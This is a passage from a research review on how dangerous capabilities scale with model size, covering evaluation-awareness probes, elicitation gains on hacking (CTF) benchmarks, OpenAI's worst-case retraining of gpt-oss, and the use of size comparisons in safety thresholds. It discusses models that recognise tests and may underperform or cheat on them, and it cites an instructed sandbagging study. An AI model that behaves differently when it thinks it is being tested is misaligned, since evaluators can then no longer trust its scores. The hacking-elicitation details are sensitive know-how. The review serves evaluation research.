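Both studies are early work. Chaudhary and colleagues' paper is a preprint, though *EvalDetectBench* also cites it as a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper. Manek's is a single-author paper from a 2026 ICML workshop. Manek tested no models above 32 billion parameters, so the signal could still grow among larger models. But a law meant for forecasting should hold for model families it wasn't fitted to, and Qwen2.5 doesn't follow this one in either study.

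### What the probe may be detecting

The depth column in Manek's table shows a clearer pattern than the AUROC scores. The best layer is near the end of the network in some of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, and much earlier in the largest ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction in a more abstract way that is available from the start.

There is a simpler explanation for the larger Qwen models. The depth for Qwen2.5 14B is 0.021, or 1/48, which corresponds to the first of 48 layers. Manek reads the activations before each layer's attention step, where the model combines information from different words. If Manek's numbering is as described, the model has not yet combined anything when the first layer is read, so the signal there can depend only on which words a prompt contains, not on any understanding of its purpose.

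The cues models use to recognise a test may change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to explain how they decided whether a prompt was a test. (Chaudhary also led the power-law study.) Among models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons were about the format of the task or details that looked artificial. At 12 to 14 billion, this share was about 60%, and in about 35% of cases the model recognised a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt.

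A model's explanation doesn't necessarily match what it computed, but Singh and Chaudhary found a similar difference when they traced how much each token contributed to the decision. In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. If this is right, equal scores can mean different things at different sizes, because a small model may be responding to the multiple-choice format and a larger one to the question's purpose. Researchers can separate these cues with prompts that combine each format with each purpose, including tests that look like casual messages. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses 5,733 prompts built this way.

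### Why a readable signal is not the same as use

A probe can detect a distinction in a model's activations even if the model does not use it. In Manek's results, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B have the strongest signals in their family, yet both answered at about chance when asked directly. Llama 3.2 1B has the strongest signal of all and did no better. Gemma 2 2B has a weaker signal than any of these but was right 77% of the time. Across all 11 models, the best AUROC is almost uncorrelated with the share of correct answers (about −0.09).

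Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's signal with what models write when they are not asked about testing. They ran six models three times on each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and had another model check the outputs for signs of awareness of being tested. The probe separated tests from ordinary use in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and most of the signs in the rest were weak or ambiguous.

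The rate was almost the same for Qwen3 8B and 32B, at 5.4% and 5.3%. For Olmo 3, Heidari and colleagues could also follow both siblings through training:

| Training stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Main training only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The final 32B model showed signs of awareness of being tested about twice as often as the final 7B model, but at an earlier stage, after supervised fine-tuning, the 7B model showed them slightly more often. Post-training raised the rate more than sixfold at both sizes. Comparing only the finished models would not reveal that the apparent effect of size depends heavily on the last stages of training.

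The probe score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention testing in its response. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted this better. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe direction, the models mentioned testing more often. This shows that the direction can influence what a model writes when researchers intervene, but not that it normally does.

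### What recognition does to other test scores

A model's ability to recognise tests distorts its other scores only if it behaves differently when it recognises one. Let A be the score the model would get if it never recognised a test, p the share of tasks it recognises as tests, and d the number of points it loses on those tasks. Then

measured score = A − p × d.

Suppose the smaller of two models in the same family would score 40% on a hacking test and the larger 60%, but each scores 15 points lower on tasks it recognises as tests. If the smaller model recognises 30% of the tasks and the larger 80%, their measured scores are 35.5% and 48%, and the measured gap is 12.5 points instead of 20. An evaluator would underestimate the larger model's ability more than the smaller one's, and would also underestimate how quickly ability grows with size.

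The error in a model's score depends on both p, how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and d, how much that recognition lowers its score. If d is zero, recognition doesn't affect the score, however common it is. If the larger and smaller models in a family both recognise almost every task and have the same d, their scores are too low by the same amount and the gap between them is correct. The value of d can also be negative, because a model that knows it is being tested may cheat and score too high.

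The studies of size above bear on p but not on d. Nguyen and colleagues did show that a model can lower its score considerably, since Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6% when they told it to underperform. But the model was following an instruction, so the result doesn't show that it would hold back on its own. Pushing the activations along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, so the signal that the probes read apparently didn't control the underperformance.

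For leading models, p is already high on public benchmarks. In the EvalDetectBench study, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified a selection of benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average. But in a separate experiment, six models also misclassified transcripts of real use as tests roughly 40% to 60% of the time, depending on which company's model had written the replies. A model that held back whenever it suspected a test would therefore also perform badly for many real users.

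The problem has already affected tests of how models tend to behave. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training, a change that presumably had nothing to do with size. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

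The EvalDetectBench researchers recommend that evaluators measure how easily models recognise a test and report this alongside the results. To compare siblings, evaluators would need to do this at every size, with questions chosen separately for each model. They would also need to estimate d, for example by comparing each model's scores on tasks it recognises as tests with its scores on similar tasks it does not.

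## Experiments that raise capability without changing size

Evaluation awareness and weak elicitation can make a model score below its real ability. Better tools, more attempts or extra training can raise the score without changing the number of parameters.

As with evaluation awareness, a poor setup distorts the measured gap between siblings only if it lowers their scores by different numbers of points. Suppose two siblings could reach 50% and 60% with the best available setup, but a poor one lowers the smaller model's score by 25 points and the larger model's by 10. They then score 25% and 50%, so the measured gap is 25 points instead of 10. Giving both models the same setup doesn't prevent this, as GPT-4.1's drop under the information prompt in the persuasion experiments illustrates.

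Experiments on a single model can show how large such losses are, but researchers have to change the setup at several model sizes to find out whether the losses distort the gap.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Anyone can retrain an open model, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with good training software and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time.

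Researchers took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and gave it more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Part of this training rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, with a command line and a web browser that blocked pages containing solutions. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

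The retrained model scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but the rise was within the confidence intervals. According to OpenAI's model card, it finished 3 percentage points below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold for hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. (The two documents disagree about whether hints led to any successes.)

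Other methods did little better. The researchers trained the model to imitate successful runs by a precursor of o3, and separately let it choose among several possible next actions. Neither added more than four points. To estimate the effect of more attempts, they fitted the curve

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α shows how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve implies that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. That is a long extrapolation, since the model card describes only 16 runs per challenge.

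Wallace and colleagues give plausible reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on tasks of that kind.

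The gains in biology were larger, partly because the released model had refused many questions. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because of refusals, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline. Two models in the same family could therefore appear to differ in knowledge when they differ only in how often they refuse.

The scoring method may also have hidden some improvement in hacking. OpenAI reported pass@12, which requires only one success in 12 attempts. If training doubled a model's success rate per attempt on a challenge from 20% to 40%, pass@12 would rise only from 93% to 99.8%. The doubling would matter much more to an attacker who gets only one attempt.

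OpenAI did not repeat the experiment on gpt-oss-20b. Wallace and colleagues say that they "focus on the more capable gpt-oss-120b", and the model card describes retraining only that model. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but it doesn't show whether retraining would help the smaller model more.

### More attempts, more time and better tools

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere got a much larger gain for far less money in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming, which solved 58% of 36 InterCode challenges on a single attempt. With eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, they raised this to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, or about eight more challenges. The model had no help from a stronger model or from outside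 information.

The most effective method was letting the model revise its instructions after each failure. Repeating the attempt also helped considerably, while lengthening attempts stopped helping after 40 rounds of interaction. The researchers also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. Brief training improved its results on new challenges. Longer training raised its single-attempt score on the practice challenges but lowered its score over many attempts, because its solutions became less varied. If OpenAI's training had a similar effect, pass@12 would tend to understate what that training achieved.

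In some situations, the gain of more than 40% overstates what an attacker would get. The baseline score allows one attempt, while the improved score counts a success on any of many attempts. That is a fair measure for someone who can copy the target software and keep trying, but it is much less relevant to an attack on a live system that locks accounts or raises an alarm after a few failures.

Longer runs often help too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 CTF challenges and found that larger budgets substantially improved results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found the same on Cybench. It scored each completed run as if it had stopped earlier, which kept chance differences between separate runs out of the comparison. On a test of defensive work, however, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with roughly a tenth of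 the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

Raising a model's token limit doesn't necessarily help it solve more tasks, even if it often runs out of tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks. Doubling the limit hardly changed its success rate.

Studies of tools and extra steps used harder tests and found smaller absolute gains. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that an agent with better tools and a searchable store of hacking knowledge solved 18 of 200 university-level challenges, compared with 8 for the baseline agent. That 5-percentage-point difference is only just larger than its margin of error. In *HackWorld* (2025), allowing more steps raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on website-hacking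 tasks by 5.6 points. Judging by the published scores, there appear to have been 36 tasks, so the gain was probably two extra successes.

### Extra training compared with extra size

*Cyber-Zero*, by Zhuo and colleagues, measured the effects of both model size and training. A Qwen3 8B trained on simulated hacking sessions slightly outperformed a Qwen3 32B without that training. The training was a form of distillation in which DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the sessions and the smaller models learned to imitate the successful ones. They learned from the text DeepSeek-V3 produced, whereas Google distilled Gemma 2 using a larger model's probabilities for each token.

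These are the challenges that the smallest and largest Qwen3 models solved before and after training, calculated from the published percentages:

| Collection | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Lead of the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 challenges) | 38 → 59 | 60 → 75 | 22 → 16 |
| NYU CTF Bench (192) | 3 → 12 | 9 → 26 | 6 → 14 |
| Cybench (40) | 2 → 4 | 2 → 7 | 0 → 3 |
| Total (323) | 43 → 75 | 71 → 108 | 28 → 33 |

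Training added 9.9 percentage points to the 8B model's total, while moving from 8B to 32B without training added 8.7. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of size, training raised the total about as much as making the model five times larger would. For Qwen2.5, training added 6.0 points at 7B, and moving from 7B to 32B added 12.4, so training had only about the same effect as doubling the model's size. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a single course of training can raise scores as much as moving to the next larger model in a family.

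Training can also help a small model match a larger one from an earlier generation. The trained Qwen3 8B solved 75 challenges, the same number as the untrained Qwen2.5 32B. The newer generation alone can't explain this, because the untrained Qwen3 8B solved only 43, and the untrained Qwen3 32B did no better than the untrained Qwen2.5 32B. After training, Qwen3 32B solved 33.4%, compared with 37.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference within the margin of error.

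Training on too little data can lead evaluators to underestimate what a model could achieve. After training on 10% of the available training challenges, Qwen3 14B scored 58.2% on InterCode, slightly less than its 60.4% without training. After training on all of them, it scored 73.6%. An evaluator who used only 10% might have concluded that more training would not improve the model.

The number of training challenges is unlikely to be the main reason for OpenAI's small gain, though. In a second study, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen3 32B's score by 9.9 points by training it on 486 successful runs from only 274 challenges, about as many as OpenAI's 264. Larger models had again produced the runs, this time in working test environments. Gpt-oss-120b probably gained less because it had already learned more of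 the relevant skills before the experiment.

The benefit of extra training depends on what training the developer has already done. If a developer trains its largest model thoroughly for agent tasks and its small model only lightly, an attacker may be able to remove much of the difference by training the small model further. The published gap would then reflect the developer's choices as much as the effect of size.

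### Reasoning time compared with size

The gpt-oss models make it possible to compare the effects of reasoning time and size, because both have low, medium and high reasoning settings. OpenAI published results for both models at every setting on ordinary benchmarks, though not on its dangerous-capability tests. These are the scores in per cent at the low and high settings, without tools for the mathematics, science and expert questions:

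| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b, low → high | gpt-oss-120b, low → high | Lead of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 37.1 → 91.7 | 50.4 → 92.5 | 13.3 → 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 37.4 → 60.7 | 47.9 → 62.4 | 10.5 → 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.8 → 71.5 | 67.1 → 80.1 | 10.3 → 8.6 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 35.0 → 54.8 | 49.4 → 67.8 | 14.4 → 13.0 |
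| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 16.6 → 34.2 | 24.0 → 44.4 | 7.4 → 10.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 4.2 → 10.9 | 5.2 → 14.9 | 1.0 → 4.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 40.4 → 42.5 | 53.0 → 57.6 | 12.6 → 15.1 |

On six of the seven benchmarks, the smaller model at the high reasoning setting beat the larger model at the low setting. The exception is HealthBench, where more reasoning hardly helped the smaller model. Medical conversations may depend more on stored knowledge, which extra reasoning can't supply.

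The measured effect of size also depends on the setting. On the mathematics test, the larger model scored 13 points higher at the low setting but only slightly differently at the high setting. On the expert questions, the gap was larger at the high setting. We can't tell from these results which pattern hacking would follow.

Reasoning training can also help a small model compete with an older, larger one. OpenAI used methods similar to those it used for o3 to train both gpt-oss models to reason. At the high setting, gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5% on HealthBench, slightly better than the earlier reasoning model o1, which OpenAI describes as much larger. But this comparison can't isolate what the reasoning training contributed, because the two models differ in other ways and OpenAI doesn't give scores for gpt-oss without that training.

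### Whether small or large models gain more

Training added 32 challenges to the Qwen3 8B model's total, a 74% increase, and 37 to the 32B model's, a 52% increase. The larger model therefore gained more in absolute terms, but the smaller one gained more relative to its starting total.

The difficulty of the test matters too. The smaller model gained more on InterCode, the easiest collection, and the larger model gained more on the other two. This is what floor and ceiling effects would produce even if training helped both models equally. Suppose better elicitation makes the odds of success four times as high for every model, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

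| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% → 8% | 10% → 31% | 8 → 23 points |
| Easy | 60% → 86% | 90% → 97% | 30 → 12 points |

The same improvement makes the size curve steeper on the hard test and flatter on the easy one. The Qwen3 models fit this explanation fairly well. On InterCode, training multiplied the 8B model's odds of solving a challenge by 2.6 and the 32B model's by 2.4. On NYU CTF Bench, the figures were 4.2 and 3.2, although the 4.2 is very uncertain because the untrained 8B model had solved only three challenges.

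Overall, training widened the gap between Qwen3 8B and 32B by 1.5 percentage points and narrowed the gap between Qwen2.5 7B and 32B by 1.3. Treating the results as independent, each change has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so even a substantial change in how steeply scores rise with model size could have gone undetected. In the CTF-Dojo study, the trained Qwen3 models solved 18.9%, 25.7% and 31.9% of the challenges, from smallest to largest, which is 5.6, 5.6 and 9.9 points above the untrained scores from *Cyber-Zero*. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from additional training, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

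AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, partly because the extra tokens let them solve harder tasks. This suggests a similar conclusion, though AISI compared model generations rather than sizes. If larger models in the same family also gain more from large budgets, testing with a small budget would understate the effect of size.

Comparing models at equal cost can nearly eliminate the larger model's advantage. Suppose a small model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a challenge and a larger one in 20%, and that the attempts are independent. With 12 attempts each, their chances of at least one success are 46% and 93%. If the small model costs a quarter as much to run, it can make 48 attempts for the same money, which raises its chance to 91%. An evaluator would therefore find a large effect of size with equal attempts but almost none with equal budgets. The equal-budget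 comparison is probably more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed.

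## Comparisons across many models and over time

A single family has too few models to show how capability usually changes with size, and its results depend on how one developer trained it. Some researchers therefore pool models from many developers and fit their scores against training compute or release date. This gives them hundreds or thousands of data points instead of three or four, but the models also differ in many other ways, including data, architecture, post-training and release date. The fitted curve describes what developers have achieved with a given amount of compute, which isn't the same as what more compute would add to a particular model.

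### How well compute predicts scores

In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curves to about 5,000 existing models, mostly from a public leaderboard, and tested roughly 2,400 more themselves. Each curve marks the 98th percentile, so about 2% of models with a given amount of compute should score above it. To see whether the curves stay valid, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the next.

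On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Competition mathematics was the main exception, because too many newer models scored above the old curve. Among models released after the leaderboard closed, the mathematics curve rose mostly at the high-compute end. The relation between compute and score was therefore fairly stable for knowledge and general reasoning but changed quickly for mathematics.

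An error of 2 points is weak evidence that a curve fits well, because a curve that is far too high, with all the newer models below it, has the same error. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalises distance from the curve, which was stable on the same four benchmarks. But knowing a model's compute reduced the average error only moderately, from 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute to 2.2 for the S-curve.

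The leaderboard also contains less information about compute than its number of models suggests. In the first quarter of 2025, 197 of its models were versions of Llama 3 8B. Comparing them shows how much post-training can change a score, but not how scores vary with pre-training compute, which was the same for all of them.

The main limitation for forecasting is that the researchers checked their curves only at amounts of compute already seen in the earlier period, and a developer's next and largest model would usually fall outside that range. In addition, none of the six benchmarks tests a dangerous capability. Zhang and colleagues did recover nearly the same curves with about 20% of the evaluation budget by choosing models carefully, and this approach could also help with dangerous-capability tests, which are expensive to run.

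### The same size at different dates

Zhang and colleagues also fitted scores against the number of parameters and the release date together. In simplified form, their model is

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + (β + θg) × ln N + a trend over time,

where q is the 98th-percentile score, N is the number of parameters, and g is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones. The effect of size is β in the early period and β + θ in the late one, so it can change over time.

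| Benchmark | Effect of size, early → late | Score for 13 billion parameters, earliest → latest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 0.25 → 0.76 | 3% → 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.00 → 0.47 | 15% → 52% |

The best models with 13 billion parameters went from solving almost none of the mathematics problems to solving nearly all of them. An evaluator who had tested only early models could have concluded that solving these problems required a much larger model.

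Size still matters in the late period, but the predicted gains differ between the two benchmarks. If the fitted effects hold at larger sizes, a model with 130 billion parameters would score about 99% on mathematics, only 5 points more than the 13-billion-parameter model. On MMLU-Pro it would score about 76%, a gain of 24 points. The coefficient for mathematics is larger, but the gain is smaller because scores are already close to the maximum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that size still limits knowledge in a way that it does not limit mathematics, which fits Li's results on obscure facts.

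The improvement at a fixed size comes partly from more training data, as well as from better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. At a constant size, training compute would have grown just as fast, or about 30-fold over three years. A newer 13-billion-parameter model may therefore be far bigger than its predecessor when size is measured by training compute.

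### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less than its immediate predecessor. The organisation's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, makes it possible to compare the two. The compute figures are estimates:

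| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with roughly a sixth of the compute, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores don't overlap. Ranking the two models by compute would have put GPT-5 well below GPT-4.5. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of the compute.

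Epoch AI labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. Estimates for GPT-4.5 also vary. The study of persuasion in conversations used 2.1 × 10^26, just over half the figure above. Even with that lower estimate, GPT-5 would have used only about a third as much compute as GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for the main training run as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training far more useful. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could spend $200 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training, or get the same overall performance by spending only $20 million on the main run and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

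OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing power for the necessary experiments, and that competition pushed it to release a smaller model sooner. Epoch expected the use of smaller models to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 counts only the compute used in the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. It is also unclear which compute to count when a larger model writes training data for a smaller one, because the larger model's own training arguably contributed to the smaller model.

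A single index can also hide differences between capabilities. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. That name usually refers to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an ECI of 134.4, about 3 points below GPT-4.5. If he is right, GPT-4.5 was worse at coding despite its higher general score. Coding matters more for hacking than most of what the index measures.

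### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

Epoch's definition of catching up is generous. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

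The true lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Testers often run open models through outside companies to keep their questions private, and part of that difference might come from those companies running the models badly. Epoch also points out that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, which would hide part of their lead.

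For hacking, AISI estimated that two leading open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On single tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking. The four-to-seven-month range therefore slightly understates V4-Pro's lag.

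AISI thinks its tests somewhat understated the open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. A later Epoch AI analysis of hacking ability, from October 2026, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the two institutes, but also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

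Models a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. Lyptus Research, whose study The Decoder also describes, measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, by how long they would take a person. Since 2024 this length has doubled every 5.7 months, and open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. On that trend, the best open model can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

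These lags weaken the claim that only the largest models can have a dangerous capability, but open-weight models aren't necessarily small. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. The lag shows how soon people outside a few companies can get a capability, and only indirectly how large a model must be to have it. Epoch AI measured the effect of size more directly in August 2025, when it found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the overall performance of the best models within a year. It concluded that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available within that time.

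If the pattern holds for hacking, hacking skills that only the largest models have today will probably reach much smaller ones later. A safety policy that applies only to the largest models would then protect against those skills for a limited time. However, AISI warns that the recent lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that its hacking results don't measure other capabilities. Persuasion or self-replication could spread to smaller models at a different speed.

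### Why a trend over time mixes several causes

The Lyptus trend fits ability against release date, and the replication trend in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also follows models over time. Newer models usually have more compute, better data, better algorithms and more post-training, so these trends combine the effects of all four.

The way evaluators test and select models can also contribute. When Lyptus allowed GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, the length of tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, from the same model. AISI's charts show the best result so far at each date, which can rise simply because more models have been included. If abilities follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 models will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean,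 and the best of 100 about 2.5, even if models aren't improving.

Suppose that scores rise by T points a year and that the logarithm (base 10) of training compute rises by r a year. Then

T = b × r + g,

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute and g is the yearly gain from everything else. If scores rise by 10 points a year and compute grows tenfold every two years, r is 0.5. The trend would look the same if compute did nothing (b = 0, g = 10) or everything (b = 20, g = 0).

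### What a within-family slope can add

Siblings come out at about the same time and share most of their methods, so the difference between them gives an estimate of b. These slopes come from the scores and compute estimates that Epoch AI publishes:

| Siblings | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 32 times | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B and 70B | 5.1 times | 7.9 | 11.2 |
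| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | 4.9 times | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Yi 6B and 34B | 4.7 times | 13.3 | 19.9 |

The slopes vary almost fivefold. Gemma 2 has the flattest, as expected when only the smaller model is distilled. The Llama 3.1 pair covers by far the widest range of compute, but the score of its 8B model is very uncertain. The slope is negative in the Llama 4 family. Maverick scored 2.5 points more than Scout with about half the compute, perhaps because it has 400 billion total parameters to Scout's 109 billion.

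With the Llama 3.1 slope of 9.0, an improvement between two models can be split into a part that compute would explain and a remainder:

| Step | Gain in ECI | Increase in compute | Part explained by compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 11.8 | 18 times | 11.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24.0 | 3.1 times | 4.5 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | 13.3 | 1.3 times | 0.9 | 12.4 |

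GPT-4.5 gained about as much as would be expected from its extra compute. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* extended a trend from eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above it. GPT-4.5 therefore isn't evidence that scaling had stopped working. By the same estimate, however, compute explains less than a fifth of the 24-point improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. With the flattest and steepest slopes above, it would account for between 2 and 10 points.

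The remainder still combines the effects of data, algorithms and post-training. Comparing two models built on the same main training run can separate the effect of post-training from the rest. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from V3, using an estimated 6% more compute in total, and released it less than a month after V3. R1 scored 6.7 points higher than V3, and most of that gain presumably came from training it to reason.

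This method assumes that a slope from one family applies to another, and that the effects of compute and better methods add up. Zhang and colleagues' results cast doubt on both assumptions, because the fitted effect of size on mathematics scores tripled between their early and late periods. Better training may have made extra size more valuable, in which case part of the gain cannot be credited to either cause alone. The largest Llama model also used only a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, so applying the Llama slope to GPT-4.5 is an extrapolation. Small errors in the scores matter too. Epoch's score for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is 4 points lower than its score for the March version, and using the June score would raise the remainder for GPT-4.5 from 0.4 to 4.6.

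Separating the causes of a dangerous capability would require running the same test on models of several sizes in several generations. Zhuo and colleagues' hacking results for two generations of Qwen nearly meet this requirement. Before the extra training, going from about 8 to 32 billion parameters clearly improved results in both generations, but the newer 32B model did no better than the older one. In that family, size mattered more than one generation of general progress, which is the opposite of what the ECI scores suggest for GPT-5.

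## Using size to judge whether a threshold is crossed

Before each release, developers have to decide whether the model has reached any capability threshold in their safety policy, even though no one has yet separated the effects of size, data and training. A capability threshold is a level of ability that requires further safeguards. Developers use comparisons between models in two ways to make this decision.

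When the largest model in a family is below the threshold, evaluators may conclude that the smaller ones are too. They may also use the trend in existing models' scores to estimate how close the next larger model will come to the threshold.

### What each inference assumes

Suppose a developer considers a threshold reached at a test score of T, and the largest sibling scores L. The usual defence of the downward inference is that a smaller model never beats a larger one, but the inference doesn't need anything so strong. If the smaller sibling can beat the larger by at most δ points, it stays below the threshold as long as

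L + δ < T.

If the threshold is 60 and the largest model scores 20, a smaller model that scores 10 points higher is still well below the threshold. If the largest model scores 55, a smaller model with the same 10-point lead would cross it.

A conclusion about real danger requires further conditions. L has to be close to what the largest model can do with good elicitation. The limit δ has to hold for every dangerous ability, even after an attacker retrains the smaller model. The danger also has to depend on what one copy can do, not on how many copies people can run.

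If the largest model in a family is below the threshold, the developer can infer that its smaller siblings are too. If the largest model is above the threshold, its siblings could be on either side, and the developer has to test them.

For the upward inference, let X be the current model's score, b the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, m the factor by which compute will grow, and g the gain from everything else. The forecast is

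X + b × log₁₀ m + g.

If the current model scores 40, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, and the next model uses four times as much compute, then compute alone would raise the score to about 52. With a threshold of 70, the next model is forecast to stay below it only if other improvements add less than 18 points. The gain from those improvements is the hardest part of the forecast to know in advance. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it was about four times the gain from compute, according to a rough estimate based on the Llama slope.

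### Clearing smaller models by comparison

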